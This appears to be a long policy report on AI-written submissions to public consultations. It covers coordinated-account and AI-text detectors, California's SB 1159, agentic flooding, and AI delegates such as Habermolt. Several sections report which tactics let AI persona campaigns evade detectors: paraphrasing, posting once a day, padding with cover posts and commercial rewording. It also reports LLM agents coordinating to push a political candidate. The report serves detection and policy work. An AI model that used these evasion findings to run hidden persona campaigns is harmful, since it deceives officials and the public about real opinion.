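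An assembly of 99 people is also a rough measure of public opinion. Even a perfect random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and this assembly's members came from the 7.5% of invited households that applied. Quotas corrected for age and region, but not for whatever made those people willing to give up six weekends. The one-vote result on cannabis therefore gives almost no indication of which side most Irish people would have taken after hearing the same evidence.

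The 99 people in an assembly also cannot supply all the facts. An engineer outside it may know, for example, that a filter fails in cold weather. The assembly therefore needs some way for outsiders to send in evidence, and an open call for evidence again lets in submissions from AI personas.

A citizens' assembly can work together with public submissions if the organisers use the submissions only to find arguments and witnesses, and don't tell members how many people took each side. An operator then gains little by repeating the same view through many personas. Staff would still have to check any personal story that mattered, but they could do so by inviting its author to speak. The drugs assembly heard roughly 25 contributions from people with direct experience of drug use or its effects, few enough for staff to meet every speaker.

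## Testing detectors of coordinated accounts against AI-written campaigns

Platforms and agencies that receive 100,000 online comments cannot meet everyone who wrote them, the way staff of a citizens' assembly can meet the 25 or so people who describe their own experience to it. They use software instead. Some programs compare accounts for signs that they act together. Others examine one text at a time and estimate whether AI wrote it.

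### How a similarity network works

Much research on coordinated accounts follows a method that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. It rests on the idea that independent people rarely make the same unusual choices again and again. It has four phases:

1. The analyst chooses a behavioural trace, such as the links or hashtags that accounts post, or the times at which they post.
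2. Software connects each account to its traces and gives rare traces more weight. It drops accounts with too little activity, for example fewer than five or ten posts.
3. It calculates how similar each pair of accounts is and keeps only the most improbable similarities, such as the top 0.5% or 1%.
4. Accounts that remain linked, directly or through others, form a cluster, which the analyst then inspects.

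The usual measure is cosine similarity. If aₖ and bₖ are the weights of trace k for accounts A and B, then

similarity(A, B) = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σaₖ² × √Σbₖ²)

The result is 0 if the accounts have no trace in common and 1 if they have the same traces in the same proportions.

Suppose 1,000 accounts post links. Account A posts a news story that 500 accounts posted, and two obscure pages that only two accounts posted. Account B posts the same two pages. Account C posts the news story and two other pages, each also posted by only two accounts. A common weighting takes the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that posted the link, which gives 0.69 for the news story and 6.2 for each obscure page.

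| Pair | In common | Similarity, all links equal | Similarity, rare links weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Two obscure pages | 0.82 | 0.997 |
| A and C | One news story | 0.33 | 0.006 |

A cluster can consist of genuine accounts, such as those of campaign group members who all post the same petition. Pacheco and colleagues warn that the method reveals neither intent nor inauthenticity. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, use data on the 2019 UK election, in which the coordinated accounts may all have been genuine. Those accounts had little influence on how posts spread. Several state-backed campaigns in other countries had much more influence, although that result comes from simulating the spread of posts through real networks.

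Simple text matching can still find many coordinated accounts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that posted identical or near-identical text between May 2024 and March 2026. The researchers looked only for copying, so their data can't show how many other campaigns reworded their posts.

### AI agents that fall into step

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate without a human directing them. On a simulated social network, ten agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 agents imitating ordinary users. In one condition, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and adopted a joint strategy.

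| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible ties within the campaign that agents formed | 74% | 89% | 89% | – |
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling agents who their teammates were worked almost as well as having them plan together. They write that the agents had no coordination guidelines, but according to their appendix, the prompt naming the teammates also contained "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents' cooperation was therefore less spontaneous than they suggest.

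The first column matters more for detection. The agents' posts had a similarity of 0.89 before any agent knew who the others were. Ten copies of one model with the same goal write alike, so a detector could link them even if they never communicate. But nobody had told these agents to avoid detection, and an operator could add that instruction in one sentence. The study also used a single model and ran each condition only three times.

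### Known campaigns among real Telegram channels

It is hard to measure what a detector misses on a real platform, because nobody has a full list of the fake accounts. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this problem by inserting their own AI-written campaigns into a dataset of messages from the messaging service Telegram, without posting anything on Telegram itself. The dataset contained 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages were about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

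Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Each fake channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news. It also published four posts a day, or one in the quietest campaigns, pushing an invented story, such as one about a fictitious relief group diverting aid convoys. The channels copied one text, paraphrased it, split it between English and Russian, or retold it in the voices they imitated. They posted within five minutes of one another or over six hours, with or without a shared link. The researchers tested 20 combinations of these settings, each over two weeks, and generated each campaign three times.

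Their five detectors looked for the following:

- identical text within an hour
- the same link within an hour
- posts in the same two-minute slots more often than the channels' activity would predict
- similar wording within six hours
- similar meaning within six hours, using a model that can match an English sentence with its Russian translation

The software calculates the strength of the tie between each pair of channels as c/√(n₁n₂), where c is the number of matching posts and n₁ and n₂ are the channels' total posts. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Suppose two campaign channels each publish 196 posts in two weeks, and 56 of them match. Their tie is 56/196, or 0.29. Two news outlets with 5,000 posts each and 300 matches have a tie of only 0.06. Without the division, large outlets that cover the same events would top the list, as they did in the researchers' first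 tests.

The table shows some of the results for campaigns of ten channels. The five detector columns give the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of the meaning detector's ten most suspicious channels that belonged to the campaign.

| Campaign | Text | Link | Timing | Wording | Meaning | Top ten |
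|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, spread out, shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Two languages, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 100% |
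| Own voices, spread out, during the Iran war | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 87% |
| Paraphrased, spread out, vague rumour | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The same, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 10% |
| Own voices, spread out, vague rumour, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3% |

Checks for identical text, shared links and timing each catch one tactic, and an operator can avoid all three with almost no effort. The meaning detector found every campaign that posted four times a day, but posting once a day was enough to hide a campaign. The detector's scoring formula helps explain why. A channel that pushes the story once a day publishes 154 posts in two weeks, 14 of them about the story, so a tie between two such channels is about 14/154, or 0.09. Five of these ties add up to 0.45, compared with 1.4 for a campaign that posts four times a day.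 A threshold low enough to catch the slower campaign would also flag ordinary channels, since a tenth of channels scored above 0.44 in a week of real data without any campaign.

The researchers also set each detector's threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels and counted the real channels it flagged. For loud campaigns, the meaning detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the quiet campaign in the table's last row, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 of 195. An analyst would have had about 40 flagged channels, of which eight belonged to the campaign.

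These errors fell very unevenly across political perspectives.

| Perspective of the real channels | Wrongly flagged, quiet campaign |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Open-source intelligence aggregators | 29% |
| Iranian-aligned | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Different detectors can flag different groups. During the Iran war, the wording detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 56% of the aggregators, but only 8% of Palestinian or Arab channels. Some groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to how similar the channels within a group are, since many relay the same news agencies or official statements. In a consultation, such a detector could also flag members of a trade union or a patients' group who draw on the same briefing.

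The perfect scores for loud campaigns are probably optimistic, because the fake channels did not react to being detected and all wrote their cover posts from the same day's headlines. Real operators can also use accounts with years of harmless history.

### Why every detector failed on the simulated platform

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram. They used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to simulate 100 channels, each based on a real channel's description, habits and past posts. Real messages from 20 official and state-media channels supplied the news. The simulation was realistic in some ways: nobody told the simulated channels that a war had started, yet their daily output about the conflict rose and fell much as the real channels' did (a correlation of 0.86).

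No detector could find a campaign in the simulations. The meaning detector had perfectly separated the paraphrased campaign from real channels, but it scored 0.61 and 0.58 in two simulated runs. Across all the simulated campaigns, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary channels to catch 80% of the fake ones.

The main reason is that the simulated ordinary channels were too much alike. They all ran on one model and reacted to the same news, so they kept publishing posts with nearly the same meaning. With no campaign present, their median score was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. A loud campaign would score only about 1.4, too low to stand out among them.

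The fake channels also published 45.5 cover posts a day instead of ten. By the same formula, four matching posts out of 49.5 give ties of 0.08 and a total score of 0.4, slightly below the quiet campaign's score. Extra cover posts might therefore also hide a loud campaign on the real Telegram, but the researchers did not test this separately.

The failure is poor evidence about Telegram today, because real channels differ from one another far more than the simulated ones do. It is a better guide to what could happen if most people wrote their posts with the same few chatbots. Genuine posts would then look coordinated, and a campaign would be harder to detect.

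In some runs, ordinary agents could see the campaign's posts, and some began to repeat its story in their own words. With the paraphrased campaign, 15 ordinary channels did so in each run. The meaning detector wrongly flagged 11 of them, so similarity alone cannot separate a campaign's members from the people it has persuaded.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Text detectors don't need an account's network or posting history, so they seem better suited to consultations. The best commercial ones are accurate on long passages. The research group Epoch AI tested three of them, in the versions available in June 2026, on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When an AI model wrote from a short prompt, the detectors missed at most 1% of its texts. When the model had five passages by a particular author to imitate,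 they missed 10% to 18%.

A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, which would wrongly flag 600 in every 100,000 people. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that organisations decide what rate they can tolerate before choosing a tool. Only Pangram met their strict limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. A BFI brief on the same research, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

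Many contributions to public forums are shorter than 500 words. Statements on Polis must be under 140 characters, or roughly 30 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Janga and Zhan (2026) explain in *How Short Is Too Short?* that length matters because many detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. When texts are a quarter as long, the standard deviation of their scores doubles. A threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, which 1% of human texts exceed, is then only 1.16 standard deviations above it, and 12% of human texts exceed it.

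This holds only if the average score for human texts stays the same at every length, as it did for Binoculars, an open-source detector. A threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts of 200 tokens flagged 29% of those with 10 tokens. Resetting the threshold for each length corrected the false positive rate, but the detector then caught only 16% of AI texts at 30 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan did not test commercial detectors, which may do better.

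Detectors may also wrongly flag people who write in a second language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. When a professional editor improved the English without changing the arguments, one detector's rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. The study used each detector's default settings and had no native-speaking authors for comparison, so it can't show how much of the error came from writing in a second language. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Consultation answers can be this short; the UK's 2023 consultation on vaping limited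 each one to 300 words.

Even a perfect detector of AI text could not show whether a comment expresses a real resident's views, because residents may use chatbots to help them write. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers, which are about as long as a detailed consultation comment. Among reviews written entirely by people, Pangram labelled none as AI and GPTZero labelled 1%. When a model had only polished a person's text, the rates were 3.1% for Pangram and 3.4% for GPTZero. When a model had expanded a reviewer's own main points into a full review, Pangram labelled more than 90% of the results as AI.

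Operators can also disguise their texts. Pangram labelled only 45% of fully AI-written reviews as AI, and another 48% as mixed, after a commercial tool had reworded them. A resident who openly asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a letter may therefore be more likely to get the "AI" label than an operator who pays to avoid it. An agency could count "mixed" as AI too, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that doing so made Pangram's false-positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT much higher. GPTZero's rate rose only a little, but it rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts.

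### One comment each

In most consultations, each person writes once, so a minimum of five or ten posts would exclude every commenter from a similarity network. Without the minimum, two people with one trace each would have a similarity of either 0 or 1, and thousands of strangers who clicked the same campaign button would count as perfectly coordinated.

Software can compare the meaning of whole comments instead, but each pair of commenters then has only one chance to match. The fake Telegram channels had 56 chances in two weeks, and the detector already performed poorly when they had 14. Commenters also respond to the same proposal, often after reading the same news reports, so their texts may resemble the uniform posts of the simulated Telegram more than real Telegram posts. An agency could test its software by adding AI-written comments to a docket that closed before ChatGPT existed and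 counting how many the software finds.

Investigators can still use technical clues, such as the IP addresses and impossible sequences of answers that exposed automated responses in the UK. These clues show how a response was submitted, but not whether it represents a real person's view. Similarity networks are more useful where participants leave a longer record, as in a council's discussion forum. On Polis, each person votes on many statements, which gives a detector many votes to compare. But people who agree with one another also vote alike, and Polis is designed to find such groups, so similar votes alone don't show that accounts are coordinated.

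### Of 2,780 flagged comments, 980 come from citizens

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 comments, of which 2% are fake. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine comments. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fakes and 980 of the 98,000 genuine comments, so about 35% of the comments it flags are genuine. That percentage depends heavily on how many of the comments are fake.

| Fake comments in 100,000 | Fakes flagged | Citizens flagged | Share of flags that are right |
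|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 800 | 96% |

A detector thus works worst in an ordinary consultation that nobody has attacked. Citizens' open use of AI lowers its accuracy further. If one in ten of the 98,000 citizens had a chatbot write up their points, and a text detector caught 90% of those comments, it would flag 8,820 of these citizens, 882 other citizens and the 1,800 fakes. Only 16% of those flagged would be fakes.

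The agency could try to estimate the number of fakes from the total of 2,780 flags without deciding which comments are fake. If it knows the false-positive rate is 1%, it can calculate that there are 2,000 fakes. But if the true rate for these commenters is 2%, the same 2,780 flags would imply only about 890. A reliable estimate therefore requires an accurate false-positive rate for the agency's own commenters.

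### Further checks or exclusion

In the first example, excluding every flagged comment would remove 1,800 fakes but also silence 980 citizens. Those citizens would find it hard to appeal because a text detector gives only a verdict and a score, with no source to check them against, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied text. Janga and Zhan recommend against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis caution against using any of the detectors they tested without human review.

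Staff reviewing a flagged comment need evidence from outside the text, for example from contacting the supposed sender, because readers could not tell Max Weiss's machine-written comments from real ones even in 2019. The detector helps by reducing the number of comments to check from 100,000 to 2,780. Staff should also contact a random sample of the unflagged commenters, because otherwise they won't learn what the detector misses.

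Staff need to check a flagged comment only if the agency wants to rely on its first-hand claims. If the agency publishes totals, it can give them with and without the flagged comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly suggests that agencies could count form letters as a sign of public concern without treating each as independent technical evidence. It also proposes flagging near-duplicate AI comments from a single entity, but similar wording does not establish that one entity sent them.

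Exclusion is easier to defend when two independent tests flag the same submission. If a second test also caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of citizens, and its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag the same 1,620 fakes and about ten citizens. Staff could contact those ten before removing anything. Another text detector would be a poor second test, because a chatbot-written letter from a real resident could mislead both.

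## California's rule that AI is not a member of the public, and AI delegates

An agency that knows AI wrote a comment still has to decide whether the comment counts. California settled the simplest case in 2026 with Senate Bill 1159, which provides that an AI system is not a member of the public, so agencies don't have to hear it. It is much harder to decide how to treat residents who write with AI or send an AI agent to speak for them.

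### Senate Bill 1159

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill in February 2026, citing the disputed emails against Southern California's gas heater rules. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no vote against it at any stage. The governor signed it on September 30, and it became Chapter 863 of the 2026 statutes. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), sets no starting date, so the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, under California's default rule.

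The bill changes definitions in seven laws:

| Law | What it lets people do |
|---|---|
| California Public Records Act | Request records from state and local agencies |
| Legislative Open Records Act | Request the legislature's records |
| Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act | Attend and address meetings of state bodies |
| Ralph M. Brown Act | Attend and address meetings of local bodies, such as city councils |
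| Administrative Procedure Act | Comment on state regulations and take part in hearings |
| California Environmental Quality Act | Comment on the environmental review of projects |
| California Coastal Act | Take part in planning along the coast |

In these laws, terms such as "person", "participant" and "member of the public" now exclude "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots". Companies and associations still count as persons. A state agency must let any interested person comment on a draft regulation, and a city must decide within ten days whether it can release requested records. From January, neither duty will apply to comments or requests from a program acting on its own behalf, though the bill does not order agencies to discard anything.

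The first version covered a different set of laws and had no protection for people who write with AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). Two of the most important provisions came in June, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) explains:

- People may use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own dealings with government, if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".
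- Nobody may knowingly use AI to represent falsely that a human being contacted or appeared before a government agency.

The ban on false representation covers an operator who uses AI to write to a council under the identity of an invented nurse. California's earlier law against deceptive bots would not have applied, because it covers only sales and elections.

### A definition without a test

The Assembly committee noted that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have" with its new definitions. When senators asked in March how a city would tell bots from residents, Cabaldon replied that there was "nothing to enforce" in the bill, according to Citizen Portal. The later ban gives officials a rule to enforce, but it sets no penalty and puts no one in charge of enforcement.

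The ban also applies only to AI, which the law defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An ordinary script that fills in a form with stolen names probably falls outside that definition. If the company behind the Southern California emails really used no AI for them, the ban would not have applied even if every email had been forged.

Agencies may check submissions with a "disclosure verification tool", which another California law requires large AI developers to provide. According to the Assembly committee's description of that law, the tools recognise audio, images and video, so they might detect a fake speaker on a video call but cannot check written comments.

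Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill partly for this reason. People can comment at a local meeting under an alias, so an official trying to confirm that a commenter is human might have to demand information the law lets people withhold. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and ignore their records request. The final text does not say how sure an official must be, or how a resident could contest the decision.

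The limit on volume is also hard to apply. It qualifies a statement that the new definitions do not "prohibit" people from using AI, but definitions don't prohibit anything. A retired teacher who sends 40 AI-written comments in a week is still a natural person. An agency might argue that 40 comments is more than ordinary participation, but the law doesn't say what the agency could then do with them.

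A campaign firm can send one AI-written letter for each of 20,000 consenting residents, so that no resident appears to send an unusual number. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported the bill partly to stop machine-generated submissions from inflating apparent support or opposition. The firm's letters could still make the residents look more concerned than they are, since each may have only clicked a button.

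### Planning objections in minutes

The bill's findings state that the threat of mass AI submissions "is not theoretical" and cite British services that write planning objections. A couple in Kent designed one of these, Objector, after spending hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. According to a Guardian report quoted by the Assembly committee, the software scans a planning application for possible grounds for objection and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. It then writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee, and can make videos to "influence councillors".

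The protection for people's own use of AI would clearly cover a Californian who used such a service once to oppose a building next door. The law therefore allows something that the findings present as a threat.

Objector can improve a resident's wording, but it can also find reasons she did not have. Suppose she dislikes a project because of the noise, and the software finds that the drainage report is out of date. The drainage point may be correct, and the council should check it. But if 60 neighbours get the same point from the same software, the council would be wrong to conclude that 60 people are worried about drainage, and it may never hear about the noise.

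### "Agentic flooding"

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for evidence that such tools are already straining public bodies. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents.

They searched 12 countries with the help of language models and started from 2,288 candidate services. A service qualified if AI could plausibly make requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. They found 84 cases in 11 of the countries, including British consultations on local plans, public comments on German environmental assessments and Japan's consultation on its energy plan.

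In 87% of the cases, AI helped by writing text with little effort, and people generally did the rest by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50; both happened in 42. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long. California's limit on volume and frequency may not help with a resident who sends one very long submission, unless "volume" includes length.

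The paper makes no causal claim, and its evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. Only 25 cases include figures over time, and in some of those the figures began rising before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials' judgements aren't fully independent, because officials read the same news about AI and may explain a surge in correspondence the same way.

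Newer reports are consistent with the paper but no more conclusive. A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party said in November that AI had helped write half of the emails her team receives, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's report. She could be right, but it is unclear how anyone counted the AI-assisted emails.

Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* says authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly, but the paper it covers describes the effects so far as moderate and considers a collapse of services unlikely. The paper focuses more on how governments will respond. Fees, limits on submissions and closed online channels are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer and less confident people most. Governments had already added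 such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. In Japan, for example, authorities blocked some submissions to a consultation by IP address.

### What effort used to tell officials

An opinion article in Computer Weekly estimates that an AI agent could appeal against a household's council tax band with one click, for about 12 pence. This helps people who have a case but no lawyer or time to write a letter. It also removes a sign of how much people care, because someone who spent a weekend on an objection probably cared about it.

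Suppose a proposed waste depot would seriously affect 100 residents and mildly annoy another 400. Half of the seriously affected residents have the time and confidence to write to the council. The table shows how many residents might write before and after AI makes writing easy.

| Residents | Letters when writing takes a weekend | Letters when it takes ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously affected, with time and confidence (50) | 30 | 45 |
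| Seriously affected, without them (50) | 5 | 40 |
| Mildly annoyed (400) | 5 | 120 |
| Total | 40 | 205 |
| Share from seriously affected residents | 88% | 41% |

The council now hears from 85 of the 100 people with the most at stake, up from 35. But their letters no longer stand out, because every letter is articulate and most come from people who barely mind. An official who still treats each letter as a sign of serious concern would overestimate the opposition. Before, she would have missed most of the shift workers and people with poor English.

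A fee would bring back some of the effort that responding used to take, but whether people paid it would depend on how much money they had as well as how much they cared. The council could instead ask everyone where they live and how the depot would affect them, then visit or phone some of those who report serious harm. It would need to make these checks anyway if it suspected AI personas, since an operator would have every persona claim to live next door to the depot.

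### Habermolt, where agents deliberate while people are away

Everyone in the waste depot example at least decided to write. An AI delegate, an AI agent that openly speaks for a particular, identified person, can take over that decision too. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where delegates deliberate with one another. It works as follows:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views.
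2. At intervals she chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those it thinks it knows enough about. It writes an opinion for her without asking her first. She can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews her on that topic.
3. Agents may propose statements for the whole group. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and a voting rule that compares them in pairs picks the winner.
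4. The user can correct anything her agent has done, and the site recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her one recent action, chosen for its risk of misrepresenting her.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Within a discussion, opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (1 means identical). In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions opened with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

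Low and colleagues suspect that the agents partly gave the language model's usual view of a topic instead of the user's. That is plausible, but only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who take part in an interview may already hold more unusual views. Similarity is also an indirect measure of accuracy, since users who really agree should have similar opinions. If the suspicion is right, an official who read the 54 opinions would be counting one model's view many times.

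Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but some probably never looked. When a user corrects her agent's notes, the change affects its future opinions but not the ones it has already submitted. The more discussions the agent has joined, the more mistakes she has to find and fix herself.

The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated how easily someone could act on them, giving average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, where 2 means a direction without specifics. Statements from a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed about how well those statements represented the agents.

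Habermolt users have agreed to let an agent speak for them, but not necessarily to what it says on a given topic. The pipeline company in North Carolina claimed similarly general consent for its emails, but a Habermolt user can at least read and withdraw what her agent wrote. Still, if she has never seen an opinion her agent wrote, it is a prediction of her view, and a consultation that counts preferences should not treat it as her answer.

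California's law does not settle whether such an opinion would count. It lets people use autonomous agents for their "own engagement" with government, but it doesn't specify whether they must have read what the agent submits. An agent that comments on 300 proposals a month would surely exceed ordinary participation, but one that comments on a single proposal might not, even if its user has never heard of the proposal.

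### Pluralistic agents

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, asked people directly what they thought of their delegates. It recruited 746 people in the United States, with quotas to match the population. Each of them helped divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy, such as limits on government surveillance and rules on consent for personal data. They did this three times, on different topics and in random order:

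- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- With a pluralistic agent, the participant answered three questions, and an AI delegate then debated for them.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated the delegate process about as fair as speaking for themselves. The study's headline figure is that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from questionnaires after each process. When participants compared all three side by side, delegates closed only a little over half of the gap.

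Participants generally agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately and said nothing they would not have said, but one felt that the delegate "was steamrolled" and another felt a loss of agency. How accurate participants judged their delegate to be explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion, so people seem to value speaking for themselves even when a delegate gets their views right.

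To measure more objectively how well delegates served the people they represented, the researchers ran thousands of debates for simulated people. In one set of 6,000 debates, the final budget overlapped by 75% with what a simulated person wanted when that person had a delegate in the group, and by 69% when they did not.

The delegate's behavior mattered nearly as much. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4. Going from the most cooperative setting to the least added about 3.1, and stating the person's preferences in numbers added 2.5. If these effects add up, a wordy, uncooperative delegate that states preferences in numbers would gain about nine points over a brief, cooperative one that does not, which is more than the benefit of having a delegate at all.

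An organiser could limit the length of messages and give every delegate the same instructions about cooperation. Otherwise, people who know how to instruct an agent would have more influence than people who don't. The simulated people may also not reflect real disagreement. When the researchers first asked for written policies instead of budgets, every debate ended as early as it could because the agents already agreed.

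### Should an agent speak for a citizen?

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should support people's deliberation without doing it for them. In their view, people who deliberate learn about an issue, become more tolerant of opponents and are more willing to accept a decision they dislike. Someone who sends an AI agent instead gets none of these benefits and may become worse at forming their own opinions. They welcome AI that translates, summarises, asks people to explain their reasoning or finds agreement among statements people wrote. They are wary of AI that writes the consensus itself, as Habermolt's agents and the Habermas Machine do.

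The pluralistic agents study partly tests this argument. Participants' own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after a delegate spoke for them, so the shift was only about a tenth smaller with a delegate. However, participants who changed their answers were not necessarily better informed. The study had no group that answered twice with no discussion in between, so some of the shift may be ordinary inconsistency. Its direct discussions were also with AI agents, so it can't show what people lose by not meeting one another.

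Enríquez and colleagues also cite experiments in which delegating votes worked worse than having everyone vote or letting the uninformed abstain. These experiments are weak evidence against AI delegates, because participants handed their votes to others to use as they judged best, whereas an AI delegate is supposed to argue for what its user already thinks.

Their argument is strongest for a citizens' assembly, where the purpose is for members to learn. It is weaker for a consultation on a 200-page draft drainage rule. Most people affected by the rule will never read it, so without delegates the agency would probably hear nothing from them. If a delegate noticed that the rule would flood its user's field, told her and drafted a comment, it would help both her and the agency.

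That delegate would still meet one of the safeguards proposed by Enríquez and colleagues, that a human should validate what AI generates. Few Habermolt users made corrections after a submission, which suggests that a delegate should ask for approval beforehand. People would take part in fewer discussions, because each would need some of their attention, but the agency would know that somebody had read and endorsed each comment.

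Critics whom Enríquez and colleagues discuss raise a more basic objection, that a community must be able to verify that a message represents its members. Their answer is that AI should help citizens express themselves instead of speaking for them. An honest organiser can follow that advice, but an operator of AI personas won't, and can call each persona a delegate and invent the person it represents. A forum that admits delegates must therefore check that the people they represent exist and have agreed to be represented.

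Even honest AI delegates might discourage some people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments or moderating a discussion, and told them at random that either humans or AI would do the tasks. People were less interested in taking part when AI would do the task, by about 0.15 standard deviations. This small effect was larger among people who worry about AI and almost absent among those who see its benefits. The survey, from February 2025, asked about AI organisers, not delegates.

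In the pluralistic agents study, participants who liked AI were more satisfied with all three processes, and everyone had already agreed to take part. A consultation that relied on delegates might therefore gain busy people but lose those who distrust AI, which would be especially misleading if the consultation were about AI. Organisers could let people choose between using a delegate and speaking for themselves, and publish the two sets of results separately.

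## Proof that each participant is one real person

Organizers of a forum that admits AI delegates have to know that a real person sent each one, and organizers of a consultation that publishes percentages have to know that nobody answered twice. A check can confirm one of these without confirming the other. For example, the check proposed in the US Congress to verify that commenters are human would not stop one person from commenting many times.

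Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, let anyone register unlimited agents with a simple program, and people could post while posing as AI. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, counted 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. A few days later the site's own count had passed 1.6 million, according to Fortune (2026).

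The ratio is an average, so a few owners may account for most of the agents. Many agents may never have posted, and nobody mistook them for citizens. But a council website that registered participants in the same way could count 17,000 residents as 1.5 million.

### What each check costs

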